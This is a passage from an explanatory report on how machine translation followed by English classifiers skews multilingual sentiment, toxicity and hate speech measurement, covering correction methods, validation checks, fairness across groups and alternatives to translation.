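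The 500 hand-labelled Malay posts also provide a simpler estimate of the share of negative posts. If the sample is random and 200 of the posts are negative, the estimate is 40%, with a margin of ±4.3 points. The correction formula gives a wider margin of ±5.6 points because it uses the hand labels only to measure error rates, not to estimate the share directly.

The method that Egami and colleagues propose, design-based supervised learning, uses both sources. It works as follows:

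1. Draw a random sample of posts, recording each post's probability of selection, and have people label them.
2. Train a model to predict the human label from the machine label, and from any other useful information about the post.
3. Use the model to predict a label for every post in the collection.
4. Correct the predictions with the errors found in the random sample.

For each post, the method calculates

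corrected value = g + (R / π) × (Y − g)

Here *g* is the predicted probability that a person would call the post negative, and π is the probability that the post entered the hand-labelled sample. *R* is 1 if the post entered that sample and 0 otherwise. *Y* is the human label, 1 for negative and 0 otherwise. The average of the corrected values is the estimated share of negative posts.

In the Malay case, about 89% of the posts that the pipeline labels negative are actually negative, and so are 22% of the other posts. The model learns these figures from the sample and predicts 0.89 or 0.22 for each post. The average prediction is 0.27 × 0.89 + 0.73 × 0.22 ≈ 40%.

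The last part of the formula corrects for wrong predictions. Suppose the ministry skipped the training and used the machine labels as *g*. Their average is 27%. In the random sample of 500 posts, people would label 200 negative and the pipeline 135, a difference of 13 percentage points. Each sampled post represents 200 posts in the collection (1/π = 100,000/500), so the method adds those 13 points to the overall estimate and arrives at 40% again. A single hand-labelled post can have a corrected value above 100, but the average of the corrected values is right.

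(Egami and colleagues also split the collection into parts and predict each part with a model trained on the others, so that no post's own human label influences its prediction.)

The table shows approximate 95% margins for the ministry's example, with 100,000 posts and 500 random hand labels in each language.

| Method | English share | Malay share | Gap between them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correction formula | ±3.8 points | ±5.6 points | ±6.8 points |
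| Hand labels alone | ±4.3 points | ±4.3 points | ±6.1 points |
| Hand and machine labels combined | ±2.8 points | ±3.4 points | ±4.4 points |

The method does not require the machine labels to be accurate, or their errors to be equal across languages. Bad labels only make the result less precise. This holds only if every post has a known, nonzero chance of being selected for the ministry's sample. The ministry could still sample one language more heavily than another, as long as it recorded the probabilities.

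Egami and colleagues tested the method on 18 datasets. In one set of tests, they used 100 hand labels and a language model's labels to estimate how common each category was. On a misinformation task, the language model was 77.6% accurate. The share estimated from its labels alone was off by 9.0 points, and the 95% interval contained the true share in only 0.6% of simulations. When the method combined both sets of labels, the average estimate was almost exactly right and the interval contained the true share in 96.2% of simulations.

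Compared with using the 100 hand labels alone, adding machine labels reduced the typical error from 5.0 points to 4.3 for misinformation, but only from 5.0 to 4.9 for toxicity, where the language model was 56.6% accurate. None of these tests compared languages, but they suggest that machine labels would help least in the languages that translate worst, so those languages would need the most hand labels to reach the same precision.

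Labellers are often hardest to find for these languages. Zaghouani (2026), in *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science*, describes a circular problem in which researchers automate because they lack human labels in many languages, and then need those labels to correct the automation. *Large Language Models* (2024), a guide for economists, treats validation data as the only remedy for measurement error in model labels, and advises anyone who can't collect such data not to use model labels.

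That seems a reasonable standard for two languages. A thousand labels is a few days' work, and the ministry has employees who speak both languages. But requiring it for studies of 50 languages would rule out most of the work researchers currently do. *Grounding the Comparative Turn in Communications*, a framework for validating multilingual text analysis, suggests that such projects validate a carefully chosen subset of languages, though it notes that this can't replace checking them all. It also notes that measurements that don't support a comparison between countries may still support statements about one country.

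### What the usual checks can miss

*Grounding the Comparative Turn in Communications* draws on a review of 854 quantitative text studies published between 2016 and 2020. Only about 45% of the studies justified the comparability of their samples across languages and cases, and only 30% compared their results with another measure.

**Labels from native speakers** are the only common check that measures the two error rates directly. The labellers need to read the original posts, and the ministry needs a random sample in every language, including English. A sample of difficult posts is good for finding mistakes but gives the wrong error rates. When Crayton checked mostly difficult answers, 66.7% of the scorer's positive labels for the neutral prompt were right, compared with 95.8% in a balanced sample.

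Even a good random sample won't include posts that the keyword search missed or that the team discarded before sampling. Labellers in different languages may also draw the line between "neutral" and "negative" in different places. If Malay labellers call a mild complaint neutral and English labellers call it negative, the corrected shares will show a false gap, and more labels won't remove it. The framework recommends training all the labellers together and, where they share a language, having them label some of the same texts.

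Annotator agreement within each language also matters. Zaghouani adopts the usual thresholds for Krippendorff's alpha, 0.67 for tentative conclusions and 0.80 for firm ones. In the large collection of European tweets by Mozetič and colleagues, no language with a known alpha reached the lower threshold.

The team can repeat the analysis with a second translation engine. If a result changes, it depends on the translation. An unchanged result may still be wrong, because both engines may have made the same mistake. The check can also miss errors from the English classifier, which is the same in both runs.

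A bilingual reader can compare the translation with the original and spot a missing "not", but may approve a faithful translation that the classifier mislabels because of its wording. The team can instead run a source-language tool on the original posts and compare its labels with those from the English tool. Where the labels differ, at least one tool is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. Matching labels can also be wrong, for example when both tools miss the same sarcasm.

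**Back-translation** is a check that appeals to teams that can't read the source language. The framework recommends it for projects that translate their texts, citing Chew and colleagues. Survey researchers have used it for much longer, and Behr's *Assessing the use of back translation* found that it raised many false alarms about translated survey questions and, more importantly, missed many real problems. In an example from Behr and Hanke (2019), a German version of "I have felt downhearted and depressed" used *depressiv*, which is more clinical than the everyday English "depressed". Translating it back produced "depressed" again, so the problem didn't show.

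Newer evidence on round-trip translation is more favourable, but mostly for judging whole translation systems. *INVAR-Agri* (2026) summarises research in which round-trip scores matched human ratings well for whole systems but only weakly for single sentences. *M-GATE* (2026) cites recent work that found strong agreement between round-trip scores and human preferences for leading language models. In *AskQE* (2025), researchers planted errors in translations and asked GPT-4 whether they were still identifiable after back-translation. About 87% to 90% were, depending on the error type. A check that loses around a tenth of the errors is useful for choosing a translation system, but much less useful for estimating a gap of a few points between languages, especially if it loses more errors in some languages than in others.

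It also matters how strictly translation is tested. Chew and colleagues sorted tweets into topics before and after back-translation. With ten or more topics, about 60% of tweets kept their topic, against 10% expected by chance, and they concluded from this that translation preserved the topics. But around 40% of tweets changed topic. If those changes favoured some topics in Hindi and others in Swedish, a comparison of the two languages could be badly wrong.

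### Testing a study of Wikipedia's war articles

In *Framing War Across Languages*, Xia and Gomez-Zara (2026) analysed 16,058 Wikipedia articles on 2,542 battles in 20 languages to see whether each language edition describes its own side differently from the enemy. They translated the articles with Google Translate and then used Riveter, an English-language tool that finds who did what to whom and looks up the verb in a list. Riveter scores power, agency (how deliberately someone acts) and sentiment. In "Jack trapped Alice", for example, Jack gets a higher power score than Alice.

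The Japanese and Hebrew editions gave their own side more power and agency than the enemy, and the English edition gave its own side more agency. The Russian edition favoured its own side on all three scores. The Arabic, Ukrainian and Vietnamese editions gave their own side less power and agency than the enemy.

Xia and Gomez-Zara's main test already removes some translation error because it compares two sides within the same edition. If translation from Arabic weakened every verb equally, it would lower both sides' scores and create much less of a false difference between them. The larger risk is that translation affects the two sides differently, for instance by mistranslating the verbs that Arabic articles use for resistance. A separate analysis compares the editions directly with the English one, and its results are more exposed to unequal errors.

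They translated the English articles into Spanish and back, so that every article had been machine-translated. This treats the languages more equally, but the errors may still differ, since Spanish may be easier to translate than Vietnamese or Arabic. They also repeated the main test with MinT, Wikimedia's own translation service. All 14 significant differences between own side and enemy reappeared in the same direction, so they are unlikely to be specific to Google Translate.

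Native speakers judged 50 extracted statements in each of four languages. The table shows how often their judgements about the verb's subject matched Riveter's scores.

| | Arabic | Chinese | Japanese | English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power | 77.6% | 76.0% | 73.9% | 68.0% |
| Agency | 75.5% | 74.0% | 69.0% | 64.0% |
| Sentiment | 35.8% | 37.0% | 53.8% | 28.9% |

Random guessing among three labels would match about a third of the time, so the sentiment scores are close to worthless here. Yet the Russian sentiment result was significant with both translation engines. Russian was not among the languages that speakers checked, but there is little reason to think Riveter does much better on it. The human check therefore gives good reason to doubt the Russian result, even though the second engine reproduced it. Xia and Gomez-Zara themselves advise substantial caution about sentiment.

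The results for power and agency are more encouraging. English did worst on both, even though its speakers judged untranslated text, which suggests that much of the error comes from the tool, not translation. Xia and Gomez-Zara found no significant difference between the four languages on these scores. But with 50 statements per language, the difference between two match rates has a margin of about ±17 points, so the check could easily miss a real difference of ten points. Speakers of the other languages also saw the English translation beside the original, which may have biased their answers towards it.

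Seven editions showed a significant difference between own side and enemy, but the human check covered only the Arabic, Japanese and English ones, leaving out Hebrew, Russian, Ukrainian and Vietnamese. Xia and Gomez-Zara acknowledge that some of the differences they found could still be artefacts of translation. They paid their 12 annotators $480 in total, so checking the other four languages would have cost about the same again. They would have needed roughly 150 statements per language to reduce the margin to ±10 points.

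## Which groups the errors disadvantage

If the transport ministry relies on its table, Malay speakers may wait longer for better buses, because the pipeline missed so many of their complaints. Such unfairness can take three forms. The pipeline may be less accurate in one language than in another. Its errors in a language may be mostly of one kind, as they are for Malay, where missed complaints outnumber false ones. Or it may work differently for groups who share a language. If the translator handles standard Malay well but not the Kelantan dialect, the table's Malay row could be roughly right even though the pipeline misses complaints from people in Kelantan.

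A common definition of fairness requires two groups to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. A tool can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other.

Suppose a platform removes posts that a classifier scores above a cut-off for abuse. Translation softens some Malay insults, so abusive Malay posts tend to score lower. These invented results are for 1,000 posts in each language, 100 of which are abusive.

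| | English | Malay, same cut-off | Malay, lower cut-off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abusive posts missed | 20 of 100 (20%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Harmless posts removed | 45 of 900 (5%) | 45 of 900 (5%) | 180 of 900 (20%) |

With the same cut-off, the false positive rates are equal, but Malay speakers get less protection from abuse. Lowering the cut-off for Malay equalises the false negative rates, and Malay speakers then lose four times as many harmless posts. Moving the Malay cut-off can't match both English rates, because the scores separate abusive posts from harmless ones less well in Malay. The platform needs a better translator or classifier. (It could also make the English results worse, which would be equal but would help nobody.)

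### Political parties

Lerner and Yvon (2025), in *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs*, tested whether translation quality depends on a speaker's party. They matched sentences from European Parliament speeches across 21 languages and recorded each speaker's party group. Five open language models then translated 23,386 sentences from 2011 in all 420 directions between those languages. The researchers scored the translations against the official versions with BLEU and COMET.

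Neither score is comparable across all language pairs, so the researchers ranked the eight party groups within each pair, from 0 points for the worst-translated group to 7 for the best. A translator that favoured no group would give each an average of 3.5. The table shows the results for the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B.

| Party group | Average rank by BLEU | Average rank by COMET | BLEU into English |
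| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Left/Nordic Green Left | 1.06 | 0.34 | 39.76 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 5.08 | 5.47 | 41.59 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 3.81 | 1.06 | 39.90 |
| Liberals and Democrats | 4.73 | 5.16 | 41.12 |
| European People's Party | 4.65 | 5.81 | 41.31 |
| Conservatives and Reformists | 3.33 | 4.32 | 40.07 |
| Europe of Freedom and Democracy | 3.33 | 3.44 | 41.54 |
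| Members without a group | 2.00 | 2.40 | 39.78 |

(The paper's text attributes the last column to a different model, Qwen3-8B, but the scores match its results for Llama.)

The three groups at the centre of the Parliament ranked high with every model, while the United Left and the members without a group ranked low. But ranks don't show how large the gaps are, as Lerner and Yvon acknowledge. In translation into English, the best and worst groups are only 1.8 BLEU points apart. The gap between source languages is over eight times as large, with scores ranging from 33.2 for Lithuanian to 48.7 for Spanish and Romanian. The party pattern is also less consistent into English, where the Eurosceptic Europe of Freedom and Democracy group comes second.

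Parties talk about different subjects, and some subjects are harder to translate, so the researchers controlled for subject, using parliamentary committees as a rough measure. They still found a statistically significant party effect in 255 to 331 of the 420 language pairs by BLEU, depending on the model, and in at least 405 by COMET. With this many sentences, though, even a small difference can be statistically significant.

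Lerner and Yvon did not run a classifier on the translations, so it is unclear whether a pipeline would misjudge the United Left's stance or sentiment more often. They want human judges to confirm the results before anyone acts on them, and they warn that results may differ for social media.

### Gender and age

Translation can also change an author's apparent gender. Hovy, Bianchi and Fornaciari (2020), in *You Sound Just Like Your Father*, took about 400 customer reviews in each of five languages, written by nearly equal numbers of men and women. They trained a classifier for each language to guess the author's gender from short strings of letters. Then they translated the German, French, Italian and Dutch reviews into English and ran the English classifier on them.

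| Source language | Women, actual | Women, predicted from original | Google | Bing | DeepL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German | 50% | 48% | 37% | 35% | 35% |
| French | 50% | 47% | 49% | 48% | 49% |
| Italian | 48% | 47% | 37% | 43% | 36% |
| Dutch | 50% | 49% | 47% | 47% | 44% |

A company that inferred gender from the translations would think that little more than a third of its German reviewers were women. The shift was significant for German with all three translators and for Italian with two, while French barely changed. The English classifier put the share of women at 49% for reviews first written in English, so it doesn't simply favour men.

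Hovy and colleagues blame the translation systems' training data, which they suspect comes disproportionately from older men. Distribution shift is another possible cause, because the English classifier was trained only on text originally written in English. The experiment included no human translations for comparison, so it can't separate the two causes. When English reviews were translated into German, 58% to 59% were classified as written by women, so translation does not always make writers seem male.

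Authors also seemed older in translation, mainly because the classifiers placed too many of them in their fifties. This result is weaker because the age classifiers had F1 scores of only 0.45 to 0.53 with four age groups, and they did worse when the researchers split the authors by decade.

Hovy and colleagues did not test whether sentiment labels become less accurate for women. A more direct problem is that translation can misstate the gender of the person a post discusses. Malay *dia* means both "he" and "she", so the invented post *dia memang tak layak jadi menteri* ("he/she really isn't fit to be a minister") could be about a man or a woman. If the translator writes "he" by default, a study of attacks on women in politics will miss some of those attacks.

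Most later tests cover translation out of English, where the translator often has to add a gender. *Multilingual Holistic Bias* (2023) found that translations scored lower on average when compared with feminine reference translations than with masculine ones. *HALF* (2025) compared how well language models translated sentences that fit gender stereotypes and sentences that contradicted them. On its scale, where lower is fairer, scores ranged from 0.121 to 0.391 in Spanish and from 0.194 to 0.573 in Arabic, depending on the model. Newer systems therefore still have the problem, but these figures don't show how often *dia* becomes "he" in translation into English.

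### Race and nationality

One way to test for bias is to change only the group that a sentence mentions. "The conversation with that person was annoying" and "The conversation with that Korean person was annoying" should get the same sentiment score. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez (2023), in *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, ran such tests in Chinese, English, German, Japanese and Spanish, on a scale from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). Their measure was

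bias = average of (score with the majority group − score with the minority group)

For gender, the result is the score for men minus the score for women. A positive result means the classifier scores the minority group or, for gender, women more negatively.

One study compared models trained on reviews in one language with a multilingual model trained on English reviews, which is the main alternative to translating text for English-trained tools. It did not test translation itself. The multilingual model was usually more biased, with exceptions such as gender bias in German and Spanish, which was smaller with multilingual models. On average, no model was biased against the majority in the tests of race and immigration, whereas gender bias was sometimes against women and sometimes against men. The extra bias came more often from the multilingual text used in pretraining than from the English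 reviews. In German, for example, a multilingual model often gave the lowest score to sentences about immigrant groups even when it was trained on German reviews.

These models are old, and the results do not show whether a pipeline would do better. English sentiment tools also have gender and racial biases, and translation can change the words for a group. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues give the example of the Japanese word *gaijin*, which means roughly "foreigner" but is more negative. Translating it as "foreigner" could therefore hide some hostility.

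The ministry could run this test on its own pipeline by changing "driver" to "Bangladeshi driver" in 200 Malay posts about bus drivers and counting how many labels change. Reading the translations would show whether the translator or the classifier caused the changes.

Comparing average scores on a translated English bias test gives limited information. *Lost in Translation* (Kumar, 2026) made this comparison for ten open language models in eight languages. The average stereotype score was lower than in English in all 70 comparisons, but an item's English score poorly predicted its translated score (correlation 0.23). The lower averages could mean less bias or just a different pattern of answers.

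### Insults that translation adds or removes

A translation can contain an insult that the author never wrote. In *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022) call this added toxicity. They used NLLB to translate 472,991 English sentences about people, such as "I am a disabled parent", into 164 languages. They found no toxic words in the English, then searched the translations with a list of toxic words for each language.

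Between 0% and 5% of the translations contained such a word, depending on the language, and all but 13 languages were below 1%. The researchers excluded languages above 5% because they considered the word lists for those languages faulty, so the upper limit is partly their choice. The rate was 1.5% for sentences mentioning sexual orientation, 0.7% for gender and sex, and 0.4% for disability and other terms about ability. It was highest for made-up words, at 3.0%, which suggests that unfamiliar vocabulary causes much of the problem. "Gangly", for instance, was translated into Catalan as a word for "bastard". Groups whose names are rare in the training text may be at greater risk for the same reason.

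The pipeline translates into English. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) tested newer systems in both directions, using an automatic toxicity detector. On average across 207 languages, the detector flagged 0.25% to 1.10% of translations into English, depending on the system, and less than 0.1% of translations out of English. The difference may partly reflect how well the detector works in each language. The researchers conclude that none of the systems adds meaningful toxicity, but caution that their test sentences may rarely provoke it. Professionals wrote those sentences to be inoffensive, so they differ from arguments on social media.

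Translation may remove abuse more often than it adds it. In *Towards Red Teaming in Multimodal and Multilingual Translation* (2024), testers tried to provoke serious errors in translation into and out of English. About 25% of the toxicity errors they found added toxicity and 48% deleted it, while the rest changed its strength. Because the testers were seeking errors, these shares do not measure how often either happens in ordinary use. *From One to Many* (2024) scored 1,000 toxic English comments with Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector, before and after translation. The scores fell in every language tested except Portuguese, though this may be partly because Perspective is less sensitive in some of those languages.

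An author may have a post removed or come under suspicion if translation adds an insult to their text. If translation removes an insult, the error harms the person the author insulted.

### Hate speech on an ordinary day

Gaps between languages can be large even without translation. In *HATEDAY*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) randomly sampled 20,000 tweets in each of eight languages, and 20,000 from each of four countries where most tweets are in English, from all tweets posted on 21 September 2022. Three people labelled every tweet. On average, 0.7% were hateful.

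The researchers then ran publicly available classifiers on the original tweets. They measured average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks hateful tweets above the others. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random one scores about the percentage of tweets that are hateful.

| Tweets | Average precision of the best classifier |
| --- | --- |
| French | 37.7% |
| Spanish | 34.1% |
| German | 19.3% |
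| Portuguese | 14.5% |
| Indonesian | 11.1% |
| Arabic | 10.2% |
| English | 10.1% |
| Turkish | 6.5% |
| India | 42.9% |
| Nigeria | 30.9% |
| United States | 12.3% |
| Kenya | 9.1% |

The average is 23.1% for the five European languages and 9.3% for the other three. French and Spanish account for most of that gap, since English does no better than Arabic. People who share a language can also get very different results, as in the four countries. However, the samples contain only 31 (Kenya) to 430 (India) hateful tweets, so some of these scores are quite uncertain.

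Classifiers did better where the targets of hate in research datasets resembled those in real tweets (a correlation of 0.76). Political hate, for example, was common in the English tweets but rare in the datasets. A shortage of labelled examples doesn't seem to be the main explanation.

These scores matter for a pipeline, even though they don't measure translation, because the translations go through an English classifier. Perspective scored 58.9% on English research datasets but only 10.1% on the random English tweets, so it would not detect hate reliably even if the translation were perfect.

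Even if a classifier had the same false positive and false negative rates in every language, a person whose tweet was flagged would be more likely to be innocent in a language where hateful tweets are rarer. Tonneau and colleagues found that 1.0% of German tweets and 0.3% of Indonesian ones were hateful. Suppose a classifier misses 20% of hateful tweets and wrongly flags 1% of the others in both languages. Among 100,000 German tweets, it would flag 800 hateful ones and 990 others, so 45% of its flags would be right. Among 100,000 Indonesian tweets, it would flag 240 hateful ones and 997 others, so 19% of its flags would be right.

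Human reviewers could catch these mistakes, but they would have to read many tweets. If they checked the 10% of tweets that the best classifier ranked most hateful, they would find 70% to 90% of the hateful tweets in most samples, but only about 40% in Turkish.

### Documented harm and plausible risk

In the best-known case of harm, from October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker posted a photo of himself next to a bulldozer with an Arabic greeting that means "good morning". Facebook translated the greeting into Hebrew as "attack them". Israeli police arrested the man and released him after a few hours, *Haaretz* reported at the time. No Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. Because the error was in the translation, having someone who knew Arabic read the post would have helped, while a better classifier would not.

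In October 2023, the news site 404 Media reported that Instagram's translation feature was adding the word "terrorists" to the English version of some users' profiles. The profiles contained the word "Palestinian", a Palestinian flag and the Arabic for "praise be to God". Meta, which owns Instagram, apologised. Translation into English had added toxicity that was not in the original text, and the error affected people of one nationality.

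Machine translation is risky in immigration screening. In 2019, the news organisation ProPublica reported that an internal manual advised US immigration officers to use free services such as Google Translate to read refugees' social media posts. This does not establish that a mistranslation led to any particular refugee being rejected. Screening has since expanded. In June 2025, the State Department told applicants for student and exchange visas to make their social media profiles public, which gives officers more posts to read in languages they may not know. The rule does not show that officers rely on machine translation to read them.

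The risk is greatest when an agency is looking for something very rare. If one post in 10,000 is a real threat, a false positive rate of 1% produces about 100 false alarms for every threat in the collection. If translation doubles that rate for Arabic, twice as many innocent Arabic speakers come under suspicion.

Companies disclose too little about their moderation systems for outsiders to say how many posts they wrongly remove or keep because of translation. Meta's 2025 study of toxic posts, *Translate, then Detect*, shows that its researchers took translation-based detection seriously, but not that the company uses it to moderate posts.

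Harm from opinion research is even harder to document, because someone would have to trace a decision back to the mislabelled posts. A ministry might cut a bus route after its pipeline missed the complaints in Malay, and the passengers would never learn why. Such decisions are realistic, since the hydrogen study offered its comparison of regions as a guide to investment.

### The cost of leaving languages out

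Analysing only the English posts to avoid these errors would also be unfair. In the invented example, the pipeline misses 40% of Malay complaints, but the ministry would miss all of them if it left out Malay posts. Malay speakers who also post in English are no substitute for the rest, because they may differ in income, education or where they live.

When a label can hurt the person who wrote the post, leaving a language out of the analysis can protect its speakers. A security agency that doesn't screen Malay posts can't wrongly flag any. Malay speakers could reasonably want a ministry to count their complaints using an imperfect translator, but object to a security agency using the same translator to look for threats. Content moderation is harder to judge because Malay speakers may be both the people writing harmless posts and the targets of abuse.

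A rule that admitted only languages that translate well would exclude most of the world's languages. *Omnilingual MT* estimated translation quality into English for 1,560 languages, using text from the Bible. Its best model reached "passable" quality for 440 of them, which roughly means that it conveyed the core of most sentences, and "good" quality for about 130. Both numbers would probably be lower for text containing slang.

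For a language that translates badly, the ministry could do without the pipeline and have speakers label a random sample of posts instead.

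## Translating into English compared with classifying the original

The ministry could use a hand-labelled sample to estimate what share of Malay posts is negative, but the rest of the posts would remain unclassified. To classify every post without translating any, it could use a multilingual classifier, train a Malay classifier on English examples translated into Malay (translate-train), or prompt a large language model to label the posts.

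| Option | Errors it avoids | Errors it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English classifier on translated posts | Poor handling of Malay by the classifier | Meaning lost from individual posts; unfamiliar wording |
| Multilingual classifier on original posts | Both kinds of translation error | Weaker results in languages with little training text or no labelled examples |
| Malay classifier trained on translated examples | Meaning lost from individual posts | Mistranslated or unnatural training examples; different errors in each language's classifier |
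| Large language model on original posts | Both kinds of translation error, and bad training examples | Uneven skill across languages; changes between model versions |

A translation error usually does less damage in a training example than in a post being classified. If the translator drops a "not" from one of 5,000 training examples, the other 4,999 outweigh it, whereas a post that loses its "not" will probably get the wrong label. But translating the training examples also creates a distribution shift, because their wording differs from that of real posts. "I don't like it at all" would probably become the formal *saya langsung tidak menyukainya*, so the Malay classifier's training data might not include the informal "x suka" ("don't like") that appears in the posts it has to label.

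### Different routes for the same tweets

In the hydrogen study, Uniyal and colleagues also tried alternatives to translating the tweets, using the same labelled English examples and test tweets. They translated the examples into Japanese, Korean and Hindi and trained a separate model for each language. They also trained the multilingual model mBERT, first on English alone and then on English plus the three translations.

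| Language | Tweets translated | Training data translated | mBERT, English training only | mBERT, English and translated training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 97.7% | 97.7% | 96.7% | 94.8% |
| Japanese | 79.9% | 75.8% | 50.2% | 78.5% |
| Korean | 86.0% | 91.4% | 50.6% | 83.6% |
| Hindi | 90.6% | 78.1% | 53.6% | 81.8% |

Translating the training data worked best for Korean, and translating the tweets worked best for Japanese and Hindi. The underlying models may explain part of this, since the Korean classifier was built on a model trained only on Korean and the Hindi one on a model that covers 12 Indian languages. The human labellers also consulted translations, which gives the translated tweets an advantage.

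Without translated examples, mBERT did little better than guessing in all three languages. It is an early multilingual model, so this result is weak evidence about newer ones. Adding translated examples raised its accuracy in Japanese by 28 points. It also gave the smallest gap between English and the worst language, 16 points compared with 18 for translated tweets, partly because mBERT did worse on English.

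### Reviews before and after translation

In an earlier study, *Sentiment Analysis Across Languages*, Kathunia, Kaif and colleagues (2024) trained sentiment classifiers on Amazon product reviews in five languages. They then translated reviews from all five into English with OPUS-MT, trained new classifiers on the combined translations, and compared F1 for positive and negative reviews. They used a BERT model made for each language (an English one after translation) and the multilingual model XLM-R.

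| Language | XLM-R, original | XLM-R, translated | BERT, original | BERT, translated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish | 0.905 | 0.900 | 0.889 | 0.899 |
| German | 0.906 | 0.894 | 0.907 | 0.897 |
| French | 0.903 | 0.887 | 0.878 | 0.891 |
| Chinese | 0.867 | 0.837 | 0.868 | 0.824 |
| Japanese | 0.902 | 0.830 | 0.892 | 0.825 |

Translation made little difference to scores for the three European languages but lowered them by about 3 to 4 points in Chinese and 7 in Japanese. It also widened the gaps between languages. XLM-R's scores were within 4 points of one another on the original reviews but spread over 7 points after translation. Japanese reviews became harder to classify than Spanish ones only after OPUS-MT translated them.

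The new classifiers were trained on translated reviews, so unfamiliar wording probably explains little of the loss. An off-the-shelf English tool might lose more. However, Kathunia and colleagues used 50,000 reviews per language before translation and 20,000 afterwards, which may have lowered the later scores somewhat. Their results for star ratings are hard to use because their table shows BERT improving after translation in all five languages, while they write that every model got worse.

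### Translating a corpus to train classifiers

Translated training data is most attractive when labelled examples exist only in English. Researchers had labelled about 50,000 English tweets and Reddit posts for five moral values (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity), but no such collection existed for any Slavic language. For *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (2026), Skórski therefore had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate the posts into Polish, for about $200.

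Skórski then trained one classifier on the English posts and another on the Polish versions, and compared their AUROC. This is the chance that a classifier gives a higher score to a random post with the value than to a random post without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUROC for Polish was typically 0.01 to 0.02 lower. The largest drop, from 0.875 to 0.828, was for authority in tweets about the slogan "All Lives Matter".

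The translations therefore kept most of what a classifier needs to recognise these values. But the test posts were also translations, with labels carried over from the English originals. The classifier never labelled a post originally written in Polish, and no Polish speaker judged whether the values still applied to the translated posts.

Skórski attributes the larger losses on authority to differences in how Polish speakers express it. That seems unlikely, because the data contain no original Polish writing. Meaning lost in translation is a simpler explanation.

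### Choosing a route for each question

In *No One Fits All*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether a program could decide when to translate. They gave the language model DeepSeek-v3.1 multiple-choice exam questions in ten languages, both untranslated and translated into English.

| Language | Accuracy without translation | Accuracy with translation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese | 86.4% | 86.0% |
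| Spanish | 86.4% | 86.8% |
| German | 84.6% | 85.5% |
| Hindi | 83.1% | 84.4% |
| Indonesian | 85.3% | 86.0% |
| Bengali | 79.9% | 83.0% |
| Korean | 36.1% | 84.8% |
| Sinhala | 72.0% | 80.0% |
| Swahili | 71.7% | 79.2% |
| Yoruba | 39.0% | 61.6% |

The average gain from translation was 9 points, or 5 without Korean. Apart from Korean, translation helped most in the three low-resource languages, Sinhala, Swahili and Yoruba. The Korean result seems more likely to come from a problem with the prompt than from too little Korean in the model's training data, the explanation the researchers suggest. In another of their comparisons, the plain Korean prompt scored 36.7% and a more elaborate one scored 77.6%.

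The program that chose between translating each question and using the original compared the model's two answers, using features such as how many words they shared. It scored 82.3%, against 81.7% for always translating. A perfect chooser would have scored 88.3%. The small gain requires running the model twice on every question.

Translation raised accuracy by 9.3 points over all questions, and by 14.2 points in the tenth of questions with the worst translations. The gain was larger there because most of the worst translations came from low-resource languages, and the model did even worse answering directly in those languages than it did with a poor translation.

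It is unclear whether the same would hold for sentiment or stance. An exam question has the same answer however it is phrased, and the listed answers can help a model make sense of a garbled question. A garbled phrase such as "x like it at all" has no listed answers to help the model interpret it. The exam questions were also originally in English, so translation partly restored the original wording, which the model may have seen in training. For reviews, Artetxe and colleagues found that the best multilingual model slightly outperformed translation. Accuracy on exam questions also doesn't measure whether translation would make complaints look neutral.

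*CulturALL* (2026), which covers questions about local culture in 14 languages, found the opposite. Accuracy was 36.4% on English translations, 8.08% lower than on the originals. Slogans and irony may resemble these questions more than exam questions, although *CulturALL* did not test stance either.

### Why toxicity results seem to disagree

Toxicity is closer to sentiment, and the evidence on detecting it in low-resource languages seems to conflict. In *Translate, then Detect*, the best combination of translator and English classifier beat the best original-language classifier in 13 of 16 languages, but the original-language classifiers had been trained on a different kind of data from the test posts. In the seven languages that had a classifier trained on the same kind of data as the test posts, translation won in only three.

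Translation helped more in languages with more available text and better translation quality, the reverse of the pattern for exam questions. The patterns probably differ because the two studies used different baselines. For this trend, the toxicity study compared translation with a small multilingual classifier. Wu and colleagues compared it with a large language model that handled major languages well and Yoruba badly, so translation could improve results more in Yoruba.

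Another result from the toxicity study supports this explanation. When the language model Llama 3.1 8B labelled the posts, translating them first gave better results in six of the seven low-resource languages. To decide whether to translate, the ministry therefore needs to know how well the available alternative works in each language, as well as which language the text is in.

### Language models on the original text

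In *GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis*, Rathje, Mirea and colleagues (2024) tested three versions of GPT on untranslated text in 12 languages, using a short instruction and no labelled examples. GPT-4 Turbo scored an F1 of 0.785 for classifying emotions in Indonesian tweets and 0.782 in English ones. The models did worse at classifying sentiment in eight African languages.

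| Language | Best GPT version, F1 | Best specially trained model, F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hausa | 0.682 | 0.826 |
| Yoruba | 0.681 | 0.800 |
| Kinyarwanda | 0.661 | 0.726 |
| Amharic | 0.646 | 0.640 |
| Igbo | 0.622 | 0.830 |
| Swahili | 0.560 | 0.657 |
| Twi | 0.505 | 0.675 |
| Tsonga | 0.448 | 0.607 |

The specially trained models had learned from tweets in the same collection, so they had a considerable advantage. GPT's average F1 in these languages also rose from 0.455 with GPT-3.5 to 0.600 with GPT-4 Turbo, and current models are much stronger.

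Using different methods for different languages can distort comparisons, because the methods can err in opposite directions. In both English and Arabic, GPT-4 labelled neutral tweets positive or negative more often than GPT-3.5 did. Machine translation tends to make emotional posts look neutral. If the ministry used a language model for Malay and a translation pipeline for Tamil, Malay speakers could look more emotional than Tamil speakers only because the methods differed.

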